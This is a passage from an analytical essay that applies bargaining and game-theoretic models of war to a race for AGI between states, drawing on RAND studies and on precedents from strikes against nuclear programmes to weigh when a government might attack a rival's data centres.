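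The value of the later period also matters. If it were worth 1 instead of 9, the leader could give the follower the early period, which would be worth at least as much as anything the follower could win by striking. The follower would then have no reason to strike, however small its losses from doing so. The more an AGI is expected to add to future wealth and power, the harder it is to compensate the follower in advance.

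The leader could also remove the follower's motive to strike by leaving it strong enough to defend its share. In the example, the follower waits if its later chance of winning stays above 4/9, or about 44%. The leader might achieve this by giving the follower chips or a copy of its AGI, which would be harder to take back than a promise.

But a leader that shared its chips or models would be giving away the source of its power. Powell uses an earlier model of Fearon's to examine bargaining over sources of power, such as strategically important territory. The two sides can avoid war if each small concession shifts power only slightly, but a side may prefer to fight if a single concession would shift it a lot. A government can deliver chips a thousand at a time, but giving a rival a copy of its best model transfers most of its software lead at once. Sharing an older model might be a useful compromise.

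### The leader's reasons to attack

A leader that expects its lead to keep growing has little reason to start a war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that rising states don't go to war in Fearon's and Powell's models, because peace lets them become more powerful. In the example, the leader gets 9 by waiting and only 5 minus its costs by fighting now, so it should make concessions, avoid provocations and wait.

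The leader's incentives change if it expects the follower to catch up, because it is then the side in decline. If the example is reversed, the leader has a 95% chance of winning now and a 50% chance later. War now is worth 9.5 − c to the leader. Waiting is worth 1 in the early period and, if c is small enough, 4.5 − c after that. The leader therefore strikes if c is below 8.5. The follower's limit was only 4 because it was much less likely to win.

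This looks like a stronger motive than the follower's, but it assumes that the leader is already almost certain to win. Against a nuclear power, that requires a disarming strike that would probably take years to prepare.

The follower's motive to strike depends on the gap widening and the leader's depends on it closing, but each could have a motive at a different stage of the same race. In the earlier calculation with a growth exponent below 1, the capability gap jumped when the leader automated its research and shrank once the follower had done the same. The follower would have most reason to strike just before the jump, and the leader when the gap was at its peak. Both could have a motive at once if they disagree about the future. For example, the follower might expect self-improvement to put the leader too far ahead to catch, while the leader expects spies to steal its model.

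Powell describes another motive for war that doesn't require any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer a war that removes the threat for good. Suppose guarding against a rival costs 1% of national income a year, and the government discounts the future at 4% a year. The present value of all that spending is a quarter of one year's income, so the state would save money by fighting a war that cost less than that and was certain to end the threat.

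The leader's motive to strike grows as more operators get AGIs, because the leader has to watch all of them, but AGIs might make the watching much easier. Ending a threat for good is also hard when other people can build an AGI from published research.

### Fear of being attacked first

Fearon compares two states that fear a surprise attack to a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

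The danger depends on how much striking first improves the odds. No peaceful division is stable if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

where p_f is A's chance of winning if it attacks, p_s is its chance if B attacks, and the costs of war to each side are fractions of what is at stake. Suppose each side would lose 15%. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, the difference is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, and any division that gives A between 45% and 55% is stable. If the attacker wins 80% of the time, the difference is 0.6 and no division is stable, since each side would need at least 65% to leave the other alone.

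Technology can favour attackers in other ways without creating a commitment problem. If it only makes attacking cheaper, fewer deals are stable. If it makes total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, states that care mostly about survival may become more cautious. The risk of a commitment problem from a new AI weapon is greatest if whoever uses it first is much more likely to win.

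Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often enough to cause a war by itself. Even the governments of 1914, which believed strongly in attacking first, had lived in peace with the same technology. That precedent is less reassuring about AGI, which might create a large advantage within weeks, because a long peace beforehand wouldn't show that the new situation was stable.

A leader that would otherwise wait might attack because it expects the follower to. In the original example, war costs the leader 1. If whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, the leader gets 5 by striking, 3 when the follower strikes, and 9 when neither does. If the follower attacks with probability s, waiting is worth 9 − 6s to the leader, so the leader should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than two-thirds likely. A rising leader has so much to lose from war that a vague suspicion shouldn't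 provoke it, but a false alarm on the day its AI breaks through could.

### Whether Herd's game is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Herd's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma makes a specific claim about payoffs, which is that an operator does better by attacking a peaceful rival than by living alongside it. If peace is better, the rivals are in a game of mutual assurance, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Here are some invented payoffs for one operator:

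| What happens | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mutual assurance |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks and its rival holds back | 8 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival attacks | 0 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking is better whatever the rival does, but in the mutual assurance game, an operator wants to attack only if it expects its rival to. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

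Only the top row differs, and its value depends mostly on whether the attack would disarm the rival. Herd's reading is plausible if an AGI can almost guarantee that a strike would disarm the rival, because even a small gain would justify attacking under the formula in the previous section. As long as rivals keep a reliable second-strike capability, mutual assurance describes their situation better.

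An operator that doesn't want to rule others may value peace as much as victory. But one ambitious operator can be enough to end the peace, because its rivals will expect an attack and may try to strike first.

Fearon argues that the need for mutual assurance shouldn't by itself cause wars between a few states, since they could talk and agree to hold back. That seems right if each knows that the other prefers peace. Obedient AGIs make this harder to know, because an operator could change its aims without persuading thousands of people to go along.

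In Herd's game, the opportunity to strike returns every year until a first strike succeeds, and this lowers the value of holding back. Suppose a year of peace is worth 1 and the operator discounts the future at 3% a year. Permanent peace is then worth about 33. A strike that has a 70% chance of bringing permanent peace, and is worth nothing if it fails, is worth about 23. But if the rival has a 2% chance of attacking each year, holding back is worth only about 20, so even an operator that wanted only to be left alone would do better by striking. Holding back becomes the better choice again if the rival's chance of attacking falls below about 1.3% a year.

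More players have two opposite effects. Each extra operator is another possible attacker, as Herd observes, but also another rival that a first strike has to disarm. The table again gives each rival a 2% chance of attacking in a given year, and it assumes that an attacker has an independent 90% chance of disarming each one:

| Operators | Chance that no rival attacks in a year | Chance of disarming every rival at once |
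|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 92% | 66% |
| 10 | 83% | 39% |
| 50 | 37% | 0.6% |

If these chances were independent, having many operators would deter a calculating attacker but leave everyone more exposed to a reckless one. But they may not be independent. If every operator runs similar software, a single flaw could let an attacker disable all of them, and having more rivals would then offer little protection.

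### Racing to deploy is a different choice

A government can race to build AGI first without interfering with a rival's program, or it can attack that program to lower the rival's chance of getting there first. Most formal models of AGI rivalry deal with racing, so their results don't directly show whether anyone would attack.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either also imposes a cost R on both, for risks such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons in the wrong hands or a conflict between great powers. The countries are in a Prisoner's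 Dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > R

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If it is smaller than R, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the gain is 16:

| What a country gets | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
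| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It is careful alone | 34 | 24 |

When R is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When R is 20, each prefers to be careful if the other is, but still accelerates if it expects the other to, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway. Governments that want to be careful therefore need some way to check on each other.

In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and collect smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. If R is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution is stable if it brings at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, caution has to bring at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close, which is also when a sudden shift in power is closest.

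*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result about a race that is already under way. An AGI worth V costs I to deploy. With probability π it is safe, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the follower gets a share S of the benefits, the payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares leading with following. Both sides rush to deploy once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

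This range can be wide. If I is 10, D is 1,000, π is 0.8 and S is 0, governments race to deploy once V passes 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5. If V is 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each government would rather lead. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower limit at 12.5.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the follower can't prevent it by holding back, because its rival will deploy anyway. Abraham and colleagues' model has the same feature when the other country accelerates. If both sides could hold back, not deploying would keep everyone safe, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. The paper explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as given, so it doesn't show that an agreement made before the race begins would fail.

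The paper also considers governments that each think their own AGI is safer. In the same example, if a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, it gains 100 by making sure its own comes first. It would therefore deploy an AGI that had no other value, and it would race harder the more it feared a catastrophe.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses games to model the rivalry between the United States and China. In a single round, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI.

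Repetition therefore has opposite effects in these two RAND studies. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it can support caution because both countries collect benefits while they wait and can respond if the other cheats. A country crippled by a preemptive strike can do neither, and the gunslingers face the same problem.

A catastrophe from a rushed AGI harms everyone, while retaliation falls mainly on the attacker, so a government may race recklessly and still be afraid to attack. But a risk that is the same whether or not the government races, and so doesn't affect that decision, can still be a reason to attack. If a rival's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do a government 1,000 units of harm, stopping that AGI is worth 200 units to the government, even if it has no hope of winning the race.

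An obedient AGI removes part of this danger because it won't escape its operator's control. If π is 1, the suicide region disappears because governments no longer deploy at an expected loss, but they still race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, obedience lowers R and can turn a coordination game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, so making AGI safer for its operator could make restraint harder to agree on.

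### Why the case for racing is also a case for war

Some Americans want their country to race to superintelligence because they think whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument. They also assume, as the case for racing does, that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Under these assumptions, the Chinese government would see an American project near completion as a threat to its existence. It might attack with cyberweapons or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

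Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race.
- The United States might hide how close it is. Katzke and Futerman think its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity would make this very difficult.
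- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. The race would then have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

The United States gains little by racing if Chinese spies can steal the results, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack.

This is a good argument against treating a race as the safe option, but it shows only that a rival would have a motive to strike. Katzke and Futerman admit that full nuclear retaliation would threaten China as much as an American superintelligence would. China would attack only if it thought the war would probably stay limited, which is what keeps c low in the worked example. A supporter of racing could also claim that the lead would be useful but not decisive. An attack would then be less likely, but there would also be less reason to hurry.

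Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and that both countries should prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. An agreement could therefore work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

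The one-in-nine figure depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would not race, and above 10 they would be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the value of racing alone low because they think even the winner would face war, loss of control of its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

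With an obedient AGI, loss of control mostly stops being a deterrent, and a ruler who expects to hold the concentrated power may welcome that concentration. The remaining deterrent is war. An operator has good reason to keep an agreement if it expects its rivals to notice a violation and attack. If it thinks it can break the agreement unnoticed, it may be in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Herd describes.

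## Whether states would in fact attack

In the bargaining example, the follower does better by striking if war would do it little enough damage and the leader is likely enough to pull away. Before attacking, a real government would also have to believe that it is in this position, find something worth bombing or hacking, and accept the risk of retaliation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that an AI race would cause a war only if it gave national leaders a motive to use force and deterrence failed, so that they thought force was a good idea despite the risks.

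### Burdette and Demelash on the pressure to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, take up both questions for RAND. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would mean politically. Four variables shape the pressure for a preventive attack:

- how leaders expect the balance of power to shift;
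- how well different kinds of attack would work;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

Conflict in this sense includes a stronger rival making excessive demands, so a government can think it inevitable without expecting an invasion.

According to the final version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

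How well an attack would work, and how much the attacker would lose, depend partly on how the rival builds its AI. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attacker could do a lot of damage with a few missiles. The study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres for this reason. Attacking the United States or China would also risk nuclear retaliation.

Whether conflict seems inevitable depends on who is ahead. Britain would probably worry much less than China about an American lead of the same size. If the AGI is obedient, a state's worry depends on how it judges the rival's government, now and in the future.

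According to the study, leaders might gamble on war if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irrevocably, that this shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without causing a general war. The last two beliefs are hard to reconcile, because you would not expect an enemy committed to your destruction to limit its retaliation.

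Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. This makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have better weapons than its target. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that doesn't exist yet.

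The study gives no number for "low", and three scenarios can't provide one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that writers differ dramatically on how likely an attack is, with Burdette's work at the low end and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's at the high end. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an attack. In Root's single-round game, both countries end up sabotaging each other, but a government can sabotage a rival by tampering with a training run, without starting a war.

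### What states did about nuclear programmes

Governments faced a similar choice when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons.

| Programme | What its rivals did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940s | Some American officials and officers argued for preventive war, but President Truman rejected it | First Soviet test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | American officials studied strikes and sounded out Moscow about joint action, then decided against attacking | First Chinese test in 1964 |
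| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme, which ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor under construction | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base; American estimates of the delay ran from months to two years |

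The Soviet case is the closest parallel to a leader with a temporary monopoly on AGI. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and could expect to lose that monopoly. According to a summary of an interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, ethical, political and normative constraints kept it from using the monopoly to conquer the world. It also had military reasons for restraint, since in the first years it had only a few dozen bombs at most, and its planners doubted that these could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. A government with a more complete advantage might show less restraint.

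All nine countries that now have nuclear weapons got their first ones without anyone bombing the facilities that made them. That count slightly understates how often states attack, because bombing may be one reason Iraq and Syria aren't on the list. But the list includes the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, whose programmes greatly alarmed the United States.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Either was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. All three were true of the United States and China in 1964, eleven years after the Korean War. The United States considered an attack but didn't carry it out, so these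 conditions are better at predicting that a government will consider attacking than that it will attack.

In the table, the states that suffered strikes had no nuclear weapons, and Israel was trying to remain the only nuclear-armed state in its region. These strikes support Burdette and Demelash's view that attacks to preserve a monopoly are the more likely kind. They also suggest that a state with AGI would be more likely to bomb a project in a country without nuclear weapons than one in the United States or China.

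### Why a data centre is not a reactor

Mueller lists possible targets: laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power stations, transmission lines, the models, and the researchers and investors behind them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination or threats. States have used or considered nearly all of these methods against nuclear programmes, but the methods would work differently against AI.

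Israel's bombing of Osirak destroyed a reactor that Iraq could not copy, but bombing the data centre where an AGI was trained may not destroy the AGI's software, because copies can survive elsewhere.

AI is also spread over far more places. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country's homeland, and that neither the United States nor China could do so without nuclear weapons. This is one of Mazarr's objections to the proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

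In some ways AI is an easier target than a nuclear programme. Commercial data centres are large, need a constant supply of power, and sit above ground, whereas Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is inside a mountain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran then published a list of dozens more facilities belonging to American companies.

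Those strikes show that a government will bomb data centres and can hit them with fairly simple weapons. But Iran was retaliating for an ongoing American and Israeli campaign, and the buildings were outside the United States. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether a government at peace would bomb data centres in a nuclear power's homeland to slow its AI research.

### What a strike could achieve

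Since software is easy to copy, an attack would mostly work by destroying chips, and the result would usually be delay. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, its research slows in proportion to the chips it loses, and the follower's research continues at the old pace:

| Share of the leader's chips destroyed | Months until the follower catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 6 |
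| 90% | 3.3 |

A new data centre takes more than a year to build, so destroying half of the leader's chips could well give the follower the six months it needs, though destroying a tenth probably would not.

Even the first of these results assumes that the leader can't make up for its losses. An AI company uses many of its chips to serve customers. If a leader that used half its chips for research lost half of its total, it could cut off its customers and continue its research at the old pace. It could also requisition chips from other companies or rent them from an ally.

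The leader could bomb the follower's data centres in return. If each side lost half its chips, the follower would be as far behind as before but would need six months instead of three to cover the distance. Such an exchange helps the follower only if it loses a smaller share of its chips than the leader does. Attacking chip plants would keep both sides from rebuilding quickly, but the follower may also depend on Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

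A government therefore has to choose between a small attack that the leader can absorb and a large one that the leader may mistake for the start of a general war. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage could let it avoid this choice if they spoiled a training run without provoking a war, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. A failed cyberattack would also warn the leader.

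Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, has urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres, which facilities to hit and with what weapons. His proposal, reported by the South China Morning Post and quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*, also asks agencies to consider the risk of general war. Such planning gives a president an option that would otherwise take months to prepare, but it doesn't mean an attack is likely. The United States also studied strikes on China in the 1960s, without carrying them out.

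A war that began for other reasons could also lead states to attack each other's data centres. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might bomb the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. States may be more likely to bomb data centres during a war than in a surprise attack in peacetime, because the bombing adds less to the risk of escalation once a war has started.

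### Recognising a lead in time

A nuclear test is hard to miss, and inspectors can look for enriched uranium before one happens, but an AI project has no equivalent moment. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Mueller, expects countries to have a fairly good idea of how much computing power their rivals have. But they may not know who controls it, because one country can run a data centre in another. They also can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, and they can't see the algorithms.

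Espionage could fill some of these gaps. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely, and doubts that American security will be good enough to prevent it. But it notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials might therefore receive accurate intelligence and consider it unimportant.

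The follower could have very little time to attack. In the earlier example with r at 3, the leader's software improves about eightfold in two months. If the follower needed those two months to notice the change, confirm it and plan an attack, it would be attacking a much stronger opponent. Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to stop the strike.

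Acting early carries the opposite risk, that of responding to a false alarm. As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival's intelligence explosion has begun. Suppose also that certain warning signs, such as a sudden switch of chips from customers to research, appear 80% of the time if it has begun and 20% if it hasn't. A government that sees the signs should put the chance at about 31%, so more than two-thirds of such alarms would be false.

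In the bargaining example, a 31% chance makes a strike worthwhile if war costs the follower 1 or 2, but not 3. A government that expects the fighting to stay limited might therefore attack on evidence that is probably wrong. Mazarr warns that without an obvious threshold for an attack, each side would study the other's AI development with an intensity "verging on paranoia".

Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a single moment that rivals could detect. He expects it to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he thinks much of it will take years to turn into usable advantages. It might come last in biology and strategic decision-making because they are so causally complex. No single step would then seem worth a war. He is probably right about factories and weapons, but less so about software and cyberattacks.

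### What leaders would have to believe

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to expect both complacency and panic. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless, since most of what happens in a data centre is ordinary business.

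On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think either power might take the same risk rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's leading AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

These reactions could follow one another, so complacency that makes war less likely now could make it more likely later. A government that dismissed the danger for years would have made no agreements and dispersed no data centres. If the evidence then became overwhelming, it would have to choose between war and submission within weeks, with little preparation for either.

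So far, neither the United States nor China has behaved as if a decisive moment were near. According to Rendall and colleagues, China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, including by allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. Mazarr reports that American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

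Mueller suggests that China might deliberately let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to put the technology to better use. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. But the plan depends on the American lead staying small enough for theft to close it, and would look much worse if AGI began improving itself rapidly.

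RAND has run exercises in which participants advised the American government during an imaginary AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, and an aggressive response need not be an attack. Still, the result fits Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs about AGI drive the pressure to act.

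Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from that claim that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. An agreement would require such warnings, yet they could also persuade someone that there is no time to negotiate one.

### Promising restraint

A leading state could try to reduce its rivals' fear by promising not to abuse its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy, and they call the alternative "trampling".

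The hardest case is one in which rivals are certain that the United States alone will get such AI. A promise the United States makes today would then have to hold when it is far less constrained, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If AI makes the country vastly richer, a financial penalty for breaking the promise that looks enormous now may become trivial.

The other difficulty is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may come to want dominance once it is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In standard models of signalling, a government can prove that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice, because its character is assumed to stay fixed. If its character can change, the same sacrifice may prove very little about how it will behave later.

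One kind of commitment, known as tying hands, is a promise that harms whoever breaks it. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. The damage has to be greater than anything an aggressive government could gain. In the bargaining example, the leading state would gain 3.5 by breaking its promise, which is three and a half times the value of everything in the early period. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the voters benefited. Other countries usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country that has lost its independence may be unable to do so.

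Patell and Guest think realistic uncertainty makes the task much easier. Rivals may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample them. In the bargaining example with a war cost of 1, the follower strikes if the chance of losing everything is above 1/7. Suppose a restrained leader would leave the follower as well off as if the lead had never opened up:

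| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | The follower waits if it thinks the chance of abuse is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 57% |

If the follower is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it has to be at least 86% confident in the leader's restraint to wait rather than attack. If it puts the chance of such an advantage at 25%, it can wait even if it thinks the leader would probably abuse that advantage. The leader's promise of restraint may not have to last forever, since the follower might expect to catch up in a few years.

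Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible instead of just less attractive. Their proposals range from changing who can authorise the use of powerful AI to hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities. Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that describes how developers want an AI to behave.

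Obedience makes that last proposal less convincing, because rivals have to trust the operator as much as before if it can rewrite the specification. Removing that ability would make the promise much stronger, but the AGI would no longer be fully obedient. An operator that wants others to believe in its restraint may have to give up some control over its AGI and find a way to prove it.

A government's promise of restraint would have to cover private companies too, because it would reassure nobody if those companies still seemed free to do as they liked. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, as an extension of American state power.

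Even a credible promise of this kind would not cover the attack that Burdette and Demelash think is more likely, because the leading state could bomb a rival's data centres to preserve its monopoly without threatening the rival's survival. Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress would cover it. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

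### Making an attack less useful

The other approach is to assume someone may attack and make sure the attack achieves little. Frelinger and Mueller call their version AGI Rideout and model it on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Under AGI Rideout, the United States would mainly make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, so it doesn't require an agreement with China.

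To make AI facilities resilient, Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing them, defending them against missiles and hackers, hardening them, and building spares. Suppose an attacker can destroy ten data centres before the leader stops the attack. If the leader's chips are spread equally over 20 sites, it loses half its chips, and by the earlier calculation a three-month lead is gone in six months. If they are spread over 100 sites, it loses a tenth, and the same lead lasts two and a half years.

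Dispersal could protect against bombing, but it would raise running costs and slow the exchange of data between chips during training, which is why companies choose a few enormous sites. It could also make the model's weights easier for spies to steal, because more sites mean more staff and more places to steal them from.

If the follower sees that the leader's data centres will be out of reach in two years, it has a new reason to attack before then. The leader could reduce this pressure by dispersing its data centres from the start, while its lead still seems too small to fight a war over, instead of moving them all into bunkers when its AGI is nearly ready.

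Protecting the leader's data centres makes an attack less useful but does not reduce the follower's fear. It may even worsen the follower's position, because a leader that no longer fears an attack has less reason to make concessions. Countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons reduce the follower's fear if the follower has them. Reliable nuclear forces already give the follower much of the protection it needs, even if it cannot match the leader's AI.

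A follower would also need to protect its own data centres, since the leader might attack them to keep its monopoly. Protecting them is harder for the follower, which has fewer chips to spread across sites and may struggle to replace any it loses. A leader that wanted to avoid war might therefore gain from letting its rival become harder to attack, though few governments would accept that easily.
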